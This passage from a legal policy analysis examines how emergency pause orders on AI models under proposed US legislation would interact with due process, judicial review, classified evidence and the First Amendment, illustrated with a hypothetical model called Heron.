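The order leaves some risk, because sixty failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 5 percent, and a patient attacker could keep trying through the website. The Secretary has to judge whether that risk is small enough, since testing cannot settle it. If the logs show website users making progress, the Secretary should tighten the order. The bill mentions amending an order to add a model but has no procedure for changing the restrictions, and Congress should add one.

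### Cases that strain the order

If Northfield had already published Heron's weights, the order would do very little. It binds Northfield, its affiliates and people who knowingly act together with them, so Northfield would have to take down its download page, but unconnected people could keep running their own copies. Northfield could then argue that its page no longer adds to the danger and that the Secretary must therefore lift the order. The government would do better to warn the 40 companies and help the manufacturer finish the repair sooner. If Northfield was only planning to publish the weights, an order that forbade publication and allowed every other use would be enough.

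Suppose 30 hospitals use Heron to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs. Under the outline order they could continue, because Northfield can easily check who they are. But if Heron's fault called for a complete shutdown, cutting the hospitals off in six hours could kill patients. The July bill lets the Secretary set a different timeline for each group but doesn't require the Secretary to consider the harm a pause would do. Congress could fix this by copying the pipeline law's list of effects to consider before issuing an order.

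An exception for hospitals is risky because a thief who stole one hospital's password could also get access to the model. The order could limit hospitals to prescription checks and give them two weeks to move to another system. It should also state explicitly that hospitals may use Heron during that time. Otherwise, a hospital's lawyers might fear that the order applies to the hospital too and tell doctors to stop using Heron immediately.

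A pause order could be hard to enforce against a foreign developer, even one the law covers. The July bill applies to companies in "interstate or foreign commerce", which should include a Chinese company that sells a frontier model to Americans. But an order takes effect only when the government serves it on the developer, and section 8 doesn't explain how to do that abroad, where formal service can take months. Congress could require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States to receive orders, as it already does for foreign carmakers. If a developer then ignored the order, the government could act against American cloud companies that knowingly helped it, but could do much less about a model running entirely on computers in China.

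The hardest case is a grave risk that isn't urgent. Suppose Northfield's next model is half trained, and the IVO expects it to be able to attack almost any power grid within a year. If a court gave "imminent" its ordinary meaning, the Secretary would have to wait, because nobody is in danger yet. The July bill offers no slower procedure for restricting the model in the meantime, so a Secretary who thought the danger was real would be tempted to call it imminent anyway.

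The pipeline law's definition of an imminent hazard depends on how long a formal proceeding would take. The FRONTIER Act has no such proceeding, so Congress would have to add one to use that definition, perhaps by letting the Secretary issue an order after a full hearing over several months. The emergency power could then be limited to dangers that can't wait that long.

The SAFE draft is better suited to this case once its main measures take effect. CAISI could require a developer to keep a specified level of human oversight, or limit the resources it puts into a new model, without claiming that disaster was close. MONITOR's approval requirement would also give the government time to refuse the model before release, though Northfield might already be using it internally.

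## Reviewing an emergency pause quickly and fairly

The Constitution bars the federal government from taking a person's or company's property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a hearing beforehand. In an emergency the government may act first, but it must then give the company a prompt hearing. The July FRONTIER Act provides for this hearing within the Commerce Department. A court can usually intervene only after that hearing, and sometimes cannot intervene at all.

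### Acting first and holding the hearing afterwards

George Eldridge, a Virginia man with chronic anxiety and back strain, lost his disability benefits in 1972 after officials reviewed his medical file. He could object in writing beforehand, but he would get a hearing only afterwards. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that this was enough. Courts still use its three factors to decide how much procedure the government owes, and when:

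1. how much the decision affects the person's interests;
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far more procedure would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and delay of more procedure.

Eldridge lost partly because his case depended on doctors' reports, which the Court considered fairly reliable. Tests of AI models are less reliable, and a pause can cost a developer $20 million a day, so the first two factors favor the developer more than they favored Eldridge. But if customers are already using a model to attack power companies, the third factor will usually outweigh both. Even then, a phone call to the developer before the order might reveal that the assessor had tested an old version of the model.

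In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court rejected coal companies' challenge to a law that let inspectors immediately close a surface mine if it put the public in imminent danger. A company could ask for temporary relief, get an answer within five days, and go to court afterwards. The law defined imminent danger by whether someone could reasonably expect serious harm before the company fixed the problem, which the Court thought was specific enough to restrain inspectors. FRONTIER's definition, "a present or impending catastrophic risk", would restrain a Secretary much less.

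The government can lose in court if the hearing comes too late. New York suspended John Barchi, a harness-racing trainer, for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. State law set no deadline for a hearing and gave officials another 30 days after it to decide. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing, based on the test. But the state had violated due process by not assuring him a prompt hearing afterward, since he could easily have served the whole suspension before anyone heard his side.

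James Mallen, the president of an Iowa bank, had a weaker case. A grand jury indicted him in December 1986 for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the agency suspended him the next month. Once he requested a hearing, the law allowed the agency up to 90 days to hold it and decide. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court unanimously held that 90 days was not too long, partly because the grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause.

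FRONTIER's hearing would probably be prompt enough under these cases, because the Secretary has a third of the time the banking agency had. But the bill lets the Secretary act without anyone independent agreeing first. An IVO's report could provide that independent check, as the grand jury did, and it would be persuasive because the developer itself had hired the IVO.

### The July FRONTIER timetable

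Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a developer has 10 days from receiving a provisional order to apply for an expedited hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of getting the application. The order lapses on day 45 or seven days after the decision, whichever comes first. If the developer applies, the Secretary must decide the application before replacing the provisional order with a final one.

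The table gives the latest date for each step, counting from the day the government serves the order. It assumes that the developer sues as soon as it gets a final order.

| Step | Developer applies on day 10 | Developer applies on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary's decision due | Day 40 | Day 31 |
| Provisional order lapses, or a final order replaces it | Day 45 | Day 38 |
| Court must set a schedule | Day 55 | Day 48 |
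| Final order lapses unless renewed | Day 135 | Day 128 |
| Sales lost before a court can review the order, at $20 million a day | $900 million | $760 million |

Applying on the first day could therefore save the developer a week, but would leave it less time to prepare its evidence. A developer that didn't apply might reach court even sooner, because the Secretary could issue a final order on day 11. But the Secretary could instead leave the provisional order in place until day 45.

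All suits must go to the federal district court in Washington. The July bill requires the court to move as fast as possible but sets no deadline for a ruling. If a developer sued on day 45 and the court took as long as either of the two courts in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the first ruling would come on day 62 or day 75. The final ruling would come on day 216 or day 245, after the original final order had lapsed and the Secretary had renewed it once or twice. The bill treats each renewal as a new final order with its own findings, so the developer might have to amend its lawsuit every 90 days.

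The hearing deadline is weak. If the Secretary misses it, the only consequence is that the department can't issue a final order. The provisional order stays in force until day 45, so a Secretary who wants a 45-day pause can get one by ignoring the application. A judge might order the Secretary to hold the hearing, but by the time the deadline has passed, the provisional order has at most two weeks left.

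### Pauses that never reach a court

No court may review or suspend a provisional order before the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary lifts the provisional order early or lets it lapse, no final order follows, so the developer can't get a ruling on whether the pause was lawful.

The bill makes a narrow exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the bill, violates the Constitution. The exception doesn't clearly cover a claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish a critic. Retaliation of this kind was one of Anthropic's main arguments against the Pentagon. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed a technician after he said he was gay. The Supreme Court let him bring constitutional claims even though the statute left dismissals to the director's judgment, holding that Congress must be clear if it wants to keep such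 claims out of court. A judge could use that rule to hear a developer's retaliation claim, but the government would answer that the July bill is clear because it lists the claims that can go ahead.

Under these deadlines, Anthropic would not have been entitled to a decision on the June 2026 restriction before it began restoring access on July 1, after 19 days. If Lutnick had served a provisional order on June 12 and Anthropic had applied for a hearing that day, the decision would have been due on July 12. If Anthropic had used its full 10 days to apply, the decision would have been due on July 22.

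Section 8 would also have helped Anthropic by requiring the Secretary, at the hearing, to give the developer all the information behind the order. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that Anthropic attributed the restriction to a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic could have tested the government's reading of that report. But the bill sets no deadline before the hearing for handing over the information. Three days after service would be reasonable, since the Secretary will already have it.

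There are good reasons to delay court review of a provisional order. The order may rest on a few hours of work, and a judge who suspended it too soon could let an attack continue. The Secretary also needs time to gather a record that a court can review. These reasons are strong for the first week or two but don't justify barring review after the order has ended. Congress could allow review starting on day 15, or on the day the Secretary misses a deadline, and let a developer challenge a provisional order after it has lapsed.

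### The Secretary judging the Secretary's own order

The July bill lets the Secretary appoint a hearing officer, but the Secretary is responsible for the decision. The same person can therefore order the pause, choose who hears the objection and reject it.

Letting the department that ordered a pause also review it is probably constitutional. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin medical board investigated a doctor and then planned to hold the hearing on whether to suspend his licence. The Supreme Court held that doing both did not by itself violate due process. Internal review is also quick, because the department already knows the evidence, and an official who learns of a mistake can correct it that day without waiting for a court.

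But the bill doesn't require anyone else to take a fresh look at the evidence. The federal law on formal hearings normally bars investigators from advising the decision-maker, but it applies only to hearings that a statute requires to be "on the record". Section 8 omits those words, so the officials who recommended the pause could probably help write the decision upholding it.

Congress could require the Secretary to borrow an administrative law judge from another agency to review an emergency pause. These judges are hearing officials with some protection from dismissal, and federal agencies already lend them to each other. The judge could have 14 days to decide, to keep the process fast. The Secretary could overrule the decision only with a written explanation. The court would then have an outsider's account of the evidence as well as the Secretary's.

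### How much evidence is "adequate"

The Secretary must show at the hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The July bill does not define "adequate evidence", but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the same standard in its rule on immediate orders. That rule, 10 CFR 2.202, contrasts adequate evidence with "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".

The nuclear rule uses this low standard only to decide whether an order can take effect before the full hearing. At the full hearing, the commission's staff normally have to show that their case is more likely true than not. Similarly, an agency can suspend a government contractor temporarily on adequate evidence but needs stronger evidence to exclude it for years. FRONTIER has no second hearing. Once the Secretary has met the low standard, a final order and each renewal need only the Secretary's own finding.

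The argument for a low standard is that waiting can cost far more than pausing. If a 45-day pause costs $900 million and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, the pause is worth its cost if it eliminates a risk of catastrophe greater than 0.09 percent. A sensible law would therefore not make the Secretary prove that catastrophe was more likely than not.

That argument applies to predictions, but not to facts about what has already happened, such as whether Heron, Northfield's model in the earlier example, broke into the test system 140 times, or whether its customers tried the attack. The Secretary should have to prove such facts to the ordinary standard before making a final order, and could then rely on a small probability of disaster when deciding how to respond. Adequate evidence would still be enough for the first few weeks of a pause.

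### What the district court can decide

The district court applies a deferential standard of review, so the judge can set aside the Secretary's final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

Suppose Northfield's own laboratory repeats the Heron test and succeeds in 20 of 200 attacks, while the IVO succeeded in 140. A judge making a fresh decision would have to work out which laboratory was right. A deferential judge would ask only whether the Secretary had considered Northfield's result and given a sensible reason for preferring the IVO's, for example that Northfield's testers had stopped each attempt after 20 minutes. If the Secretary had ignored Northfield's result, the order would probably fail.

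Judges doing this kind of review normally look only at the evidence the agency had when it decided, so Northfield would have to finish its own test in time for the Commerce hearing. A test finished on day 60 might support a request to lift the order, but it would be of little use in the lawsuit.

Judges have good reason to defer to agencies on the science. In *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told lower courts to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Predictions about AI risk fit that description well. But an official with a weak case can then avoid scrutiny by citing technical uncertainty.

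Deference has limits. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to interpret statutes themselves, so they would give little deference to the Secretary's definition of "imminent". Judges can also reject a false explanation. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a Commerce Secretary's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that he had decided to add the question first and looked for a reason afterwards. A developer that suspected a political motive would want similar evidence, such as emails sent before the order.

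Courts have less reason to defer to officials as a pause gets longer, because after six months the officials have had time to repeat the tests and answer the objections. Congress could keep the deferential standard for the first final order and require closer court review, with new evidence from both sides, at the second renewal.

### Suspending the order during the lawsuit

A lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend a pause order. This is clearly right, because otherwise any developer could end a pause within an hour by filing one. The harder question is when a judge should be able to grant a stay.

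The usual test for a stay, which the Supreme Court described in *Nken v. Holder* (2009), is much like the one for a preliminary injunction, so a challenger that will probably win can get relief before the judge decides the case. The July FRONTIER Act seems to replace this test. Under the Act, a judge may "stay a final order only if the court determines that such order is" arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Read literally, this requires the judge to decide the whole case before granting temporary relief.

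A judge who is 80 percent sure that an order is unlawful should be able to grant some relief while checking the rest of the evidence, even if the drafters wanted to stop judges from releasing a dangerous model on a first impression, as they may have. A partial stay would often be best. In the Heron case, a judge could let Northfield sell automated access to companies whose identity it had checked, and keep everyone else out until the final ruling.

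Developers also need interim relief because they can't recover their losses later. Section 8 provides no compensation for a mistaken pause, and the general law that makes the government pay a winning party's legal fees excludes large companies. Full compensation might deter a Secretary from acting at all, since one mistake could cost the department more than several years of its AI spending. An earlier and more flexible stay would limit developers' losses at no cost to the government.

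### Challenging an order by disobeying it

A developer might ignore the order, wait for the government to sue and then argue that the order was invalid. The July bill prevents this for final orders by forbidding the court to reconsider their validity in an enforcement case.

The main precedent is *Yakus v. United States* (1944). Albert Yakus, a Massachusetts meat dealer, sold beef above the wartime price limit. Congress had required anyone who objected to a limit to protest to the price administrator within a short period and then go to a special court. Yakus hadn't done so, and the judge at his criminal trial refused to consider whether the limit was valid. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he could have challenged the limit through that process.

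Congress has to state such a rule explicitly. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that parties in civil enforcement cases can normally dispute an agency's reading of the law unless Congress has said otherwise. FRONTIER includes an explicit rule, so courts would probably uphold it against a developer that had a fair chance to sue first. The rule also makes sense because a developer that believes an order is wrong can challenge it in court while the model is off, without exposing anyone to the risk that the developer is mistaken.

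The rule is harder to defend for others bound by an order, because a cloud company that knowingly helps a developer break an order can face the same penalties, but only the developer can apply for a hearing. Congress could let the cloud company apply too, or let it raise in its defense any objection it had no earlier chance to make.

Provisional orders raise an even more serious problem. Wilfully breaking one can lead to ten years in prison, yet no court can review the order unless a final order follows. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the government had prosecuted two men for re-entering the country after a deportation hearing so flawed that they had no real chance to appeal. The Supreme Court held that the government couldn't use the result of an administrative hearing to prove a crime if meaningful judicial review of that result had been unavailable. Northfield's engineers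 would have a strong argument that section 8 has the same defect.

### Cases that expire before judgment

Federal courts can decide only live disputes, so once a pause order has lapsed, a judge will usually dismiss the lawsuit against it as moot, even if the developer was probably right.

Courts make an exception for disputes that end before a court can decide them and are likely to happen again to the same party. In *Kingdomware v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court decided a dispute over government contracts that had already ended, finding that two years was too short for a full court case. A 90-day order would easily be short enough, but the developer would also need to show that it could reasonably expect another similar order. FRONTIER makes this harder because it bars the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different. This rule protects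 developers from repeated pauses, but it could also prevent them from getting a ruling on the first one.

The government also can't always avoid a ruling by reversing its decision. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials removed a man from the no-fly list after he sued, and told the court that they wouldn't relist him based on the information they then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't relist him on similar grounds. A developer could cite this decision if the Secretary lifted a final order a week before trial.

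A more dependable solution would be to let developers sue for nominal damages, perhaps one dollar. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the Supreme Court held that such a claim can let a case continue after the unlawful conduct has stopped. Congress would have to explicitly allow these suits, since people normally can't sue the federal government for damages without its consent. The Treasury would lose almost nothing, and the next Secretary would know from the court's ruling what evidence is expected.

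### Other routes to review

The Lieu-Moran AI Kill Switch Act would give a developer 48 hours to ask the Department of Homeland Security to reconsider an order, and would then send the dispute to the D.C. Circuit. If the department answered quickly, the developer could reach a court weeks earlier than under FRONTIER. The dispute would also skip a layer of appeal.

The disadvantage is that an appeals court works from documents and rarely hears witnesses. After two or three days, the documents might consist only of a test summary, some logs and a letter of objection from the developer. The bill would help because, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, it includes a duty to preserve forensic records after an incident, such as model weights and telemetry, so either side could rerun a disputed test on the same model.

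The D.C. Circuit isn't necessarily fast, either. Congress gave it sole jurisdiction over challenges to the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban. TikTok sued in May 2024 and got a decision 213 days later. Because the ban was about to begin, the Supreme Court then decided the case only 30 days after agreeing to hear it, so judges can evidently move quickly when the law sets a deadline.

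Anthropic's proposed provisional remedy would provide such a date, because it ends unless a court upholds it in time. A slow court costs the developer money under FRONTIER, but under Anthropic's version it would let the model back on sale. If Congress set the period at 21 days, a judge as quick as the one in Anthropic's California case would rule in time, but if the court were as slow as the D.C. Circuit, the model would return to sale before any ruling.

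A sensible compromise would be a 14-day limit, with one 14-day extension if the judge needs more time. Federal courts use nearly the same limits for restraining orders that they issue without hearing from the other side. To continue the pause past day 28, the government would have to persuade a judge that it had adequate evidence, and the full review could follow. The Secretary would lose some control, but could easily persuade a judge within four weeks if the case were as strong as the Heron case.

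The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promises due process under the SAFE AI Act, but its November announcement does not describe a hearing or a way to go to court. If Congress enacted an emergency power without special rules on court review, the Administrative Procedure Act would normally apply. An order that takes effect immediately and binds the developer will usually count as final under that law, so the developer could sue on the first day and ask for a stay under the usual test. On this point, a developer would be better off with no review clause than with FRONTIER's detailed one. But developers could sue in different parts of the country and get conflicting rulings.

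Under MONITOR's approval requirement, by contrast, the main danger for a developer is that the agency never decides. A developer whose model has never been on sale also has a weaker due process claim than one that loses a product it already sells. Courts can order an agency to act after an unreasonable delay, but they give agencies a lot of time, and a model might be obsolete before a court stepped in. A licensing law therefore needs a deadline for the decision and a rule for what happens when the agency misses it.

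Withdrawing a licence after release would have the same effect as a pause. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to give written notice and a chance to comply before it withdraws a licence, unless the violation is wilful or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. Those exceptions would cover most AI emergencies, so MONITOR's licence holders would need the same prompt hearing afterwards as FRONTIER's developers.

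### Secret evidence

Some of the best evidence for a pause may be classified, such as an intercepted message in which a hostile government discusses using the model. Orders under the Lieu-Moran bill could rely on this kind of evidence, since Homeland Security would have to consult the director of national intelligence before giving one.

The D.C. Circuit set a minimum for such cases in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, a Chinese-owned US company, had bought wind-farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. President Obama ordered it to sell them on national-security grounds without telling it why. The court held that Ralls was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence.

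The July FRONTIER Act, as written, gives developers more access to the government's evidence. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over "all information on which the Secretary relied", with no exception for secrets, although the bill allows a classified annex in reports to Congress. A Secretary with an intercepted message would have to either give it to the developer, which could expose a spy, or leave it out of the case, which could make a strong order look weak.

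Congress could let the Secretary show classified evidence only to lawyers and engineers with security clearances. This would be easier in AI than in most industries, because leading developers already work for defense and intelligence agencies and employ cleared staff. An engineer is at least as important as a lawyer, since a lawyer may not notice if logs used as evidence came from a different model. If even cleared staff can't see the evidence, the government could give them an unclassified summary and let the judge compare it with the original.

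Courts are sometimes uncomfortable with evidence that only one side has seen. In the TikTok case, the government filed classified material that the company couldn't read, and the Supreme Court upheld the law without relying on it. A Secretary would be wise to include enough open evidence to justify the order without secret material, such as a test that another laboratory can repeat.

### Technical advisers for judges

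A federal judge in Washington may hear a drug case and a dispute about model weights on the same day. Judges can appoint their own experts, but this is often slow. In the 1990s, a federal judge handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed a panel of four scientists to review whether the implants caused disease, and the panel took about two years to report.

The court would need advisers from the first day of an AI case. It could keep a list of perhaps 15 specialists with security clearances, check them for conflicts of interest every year, and assign two to each case. Since 2015, Congress has required the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to keep a similar list of outside advisers, which can include experts in communications technology. It would be difficult to find 15 people with no ties to the five leading developers or their rivals. Retired researchers and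 university staff are probably the best candidates.

An adviser who talks to the judge in private can also end up effectively deciding the case. If the adviser mistakenly said that a minor update had left Heron unable to attack the control system, neither side could correct the mistake. The adviser should put any important advice in writing and give both sides a day to reply. The adviser should also stick to explaining the evidence, because a deferential judge isn't supposed to run a new test and replace the Secretary's result with it.

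### Whether pausing a model restrains speech

A developer could also argue that a pause violates the First Amendment. A chatbot produces text that people read, so an order stopping it might be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is published. Courts are especially suspicious of such bans.

Ronald Freedman showed a film in his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, although the state admitted that they would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the censorship system had too few safeguards. The Court required censors to prove that a film was unprotected, and to either approve it or go to court within a short, fixed time. It also required the court hearing the case to decide promptly. Section 8 would fairly clearly fail this test, because it makes the developer go to court, can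 make it wait up to 45 days to do so, and sets no deadline for the judge.

It is much less clear whether the test applies. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption software online despite export controls, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Model weights are harder to describe as speech, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what the author thinks. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. But users may have their own right to receive information, even if a machine produced it.

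The reason for the order matters too. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that *Freedman*'s rules do not apply to permits issued without regard to what people want to say, in that case permits for large park events. An order that cuts off Heron's automated access because Heron breaks into control systems is similar, since it concerns what the model does. An order that stops a model from explaining how to grow a virus is closer to censorship, because it depends on the content of the answers. A court might still uphold it, given the danger, but would want to decide quickly.

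Publishing weights is probably the hardest case. A researcher who wants to share a model with other scientists has a better speech claim than a company selling subscriptions, but nobody can undo the publication if the claim fails. *Freedman* allows a brief restraint that keeps things as they are until a judge rules. That would support a short ban on publication with a fast hearing and count against a 45-day ban with no access to a court.

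A developer could make this argument on the first day of a FRONTIER pause, because the bill's exception covers claims that section 8 is unconstitutional. Since the developer couldn't yet ask a judge to check the facts, it would have a strong reason to challenge the whole law. A judge who agreed might block the emergency power for every model, including a later one that really was helping someone attack a power grid. Allowing court review within two weeks would give the developer a narrower case to bring and remove much of the constitutional objection.
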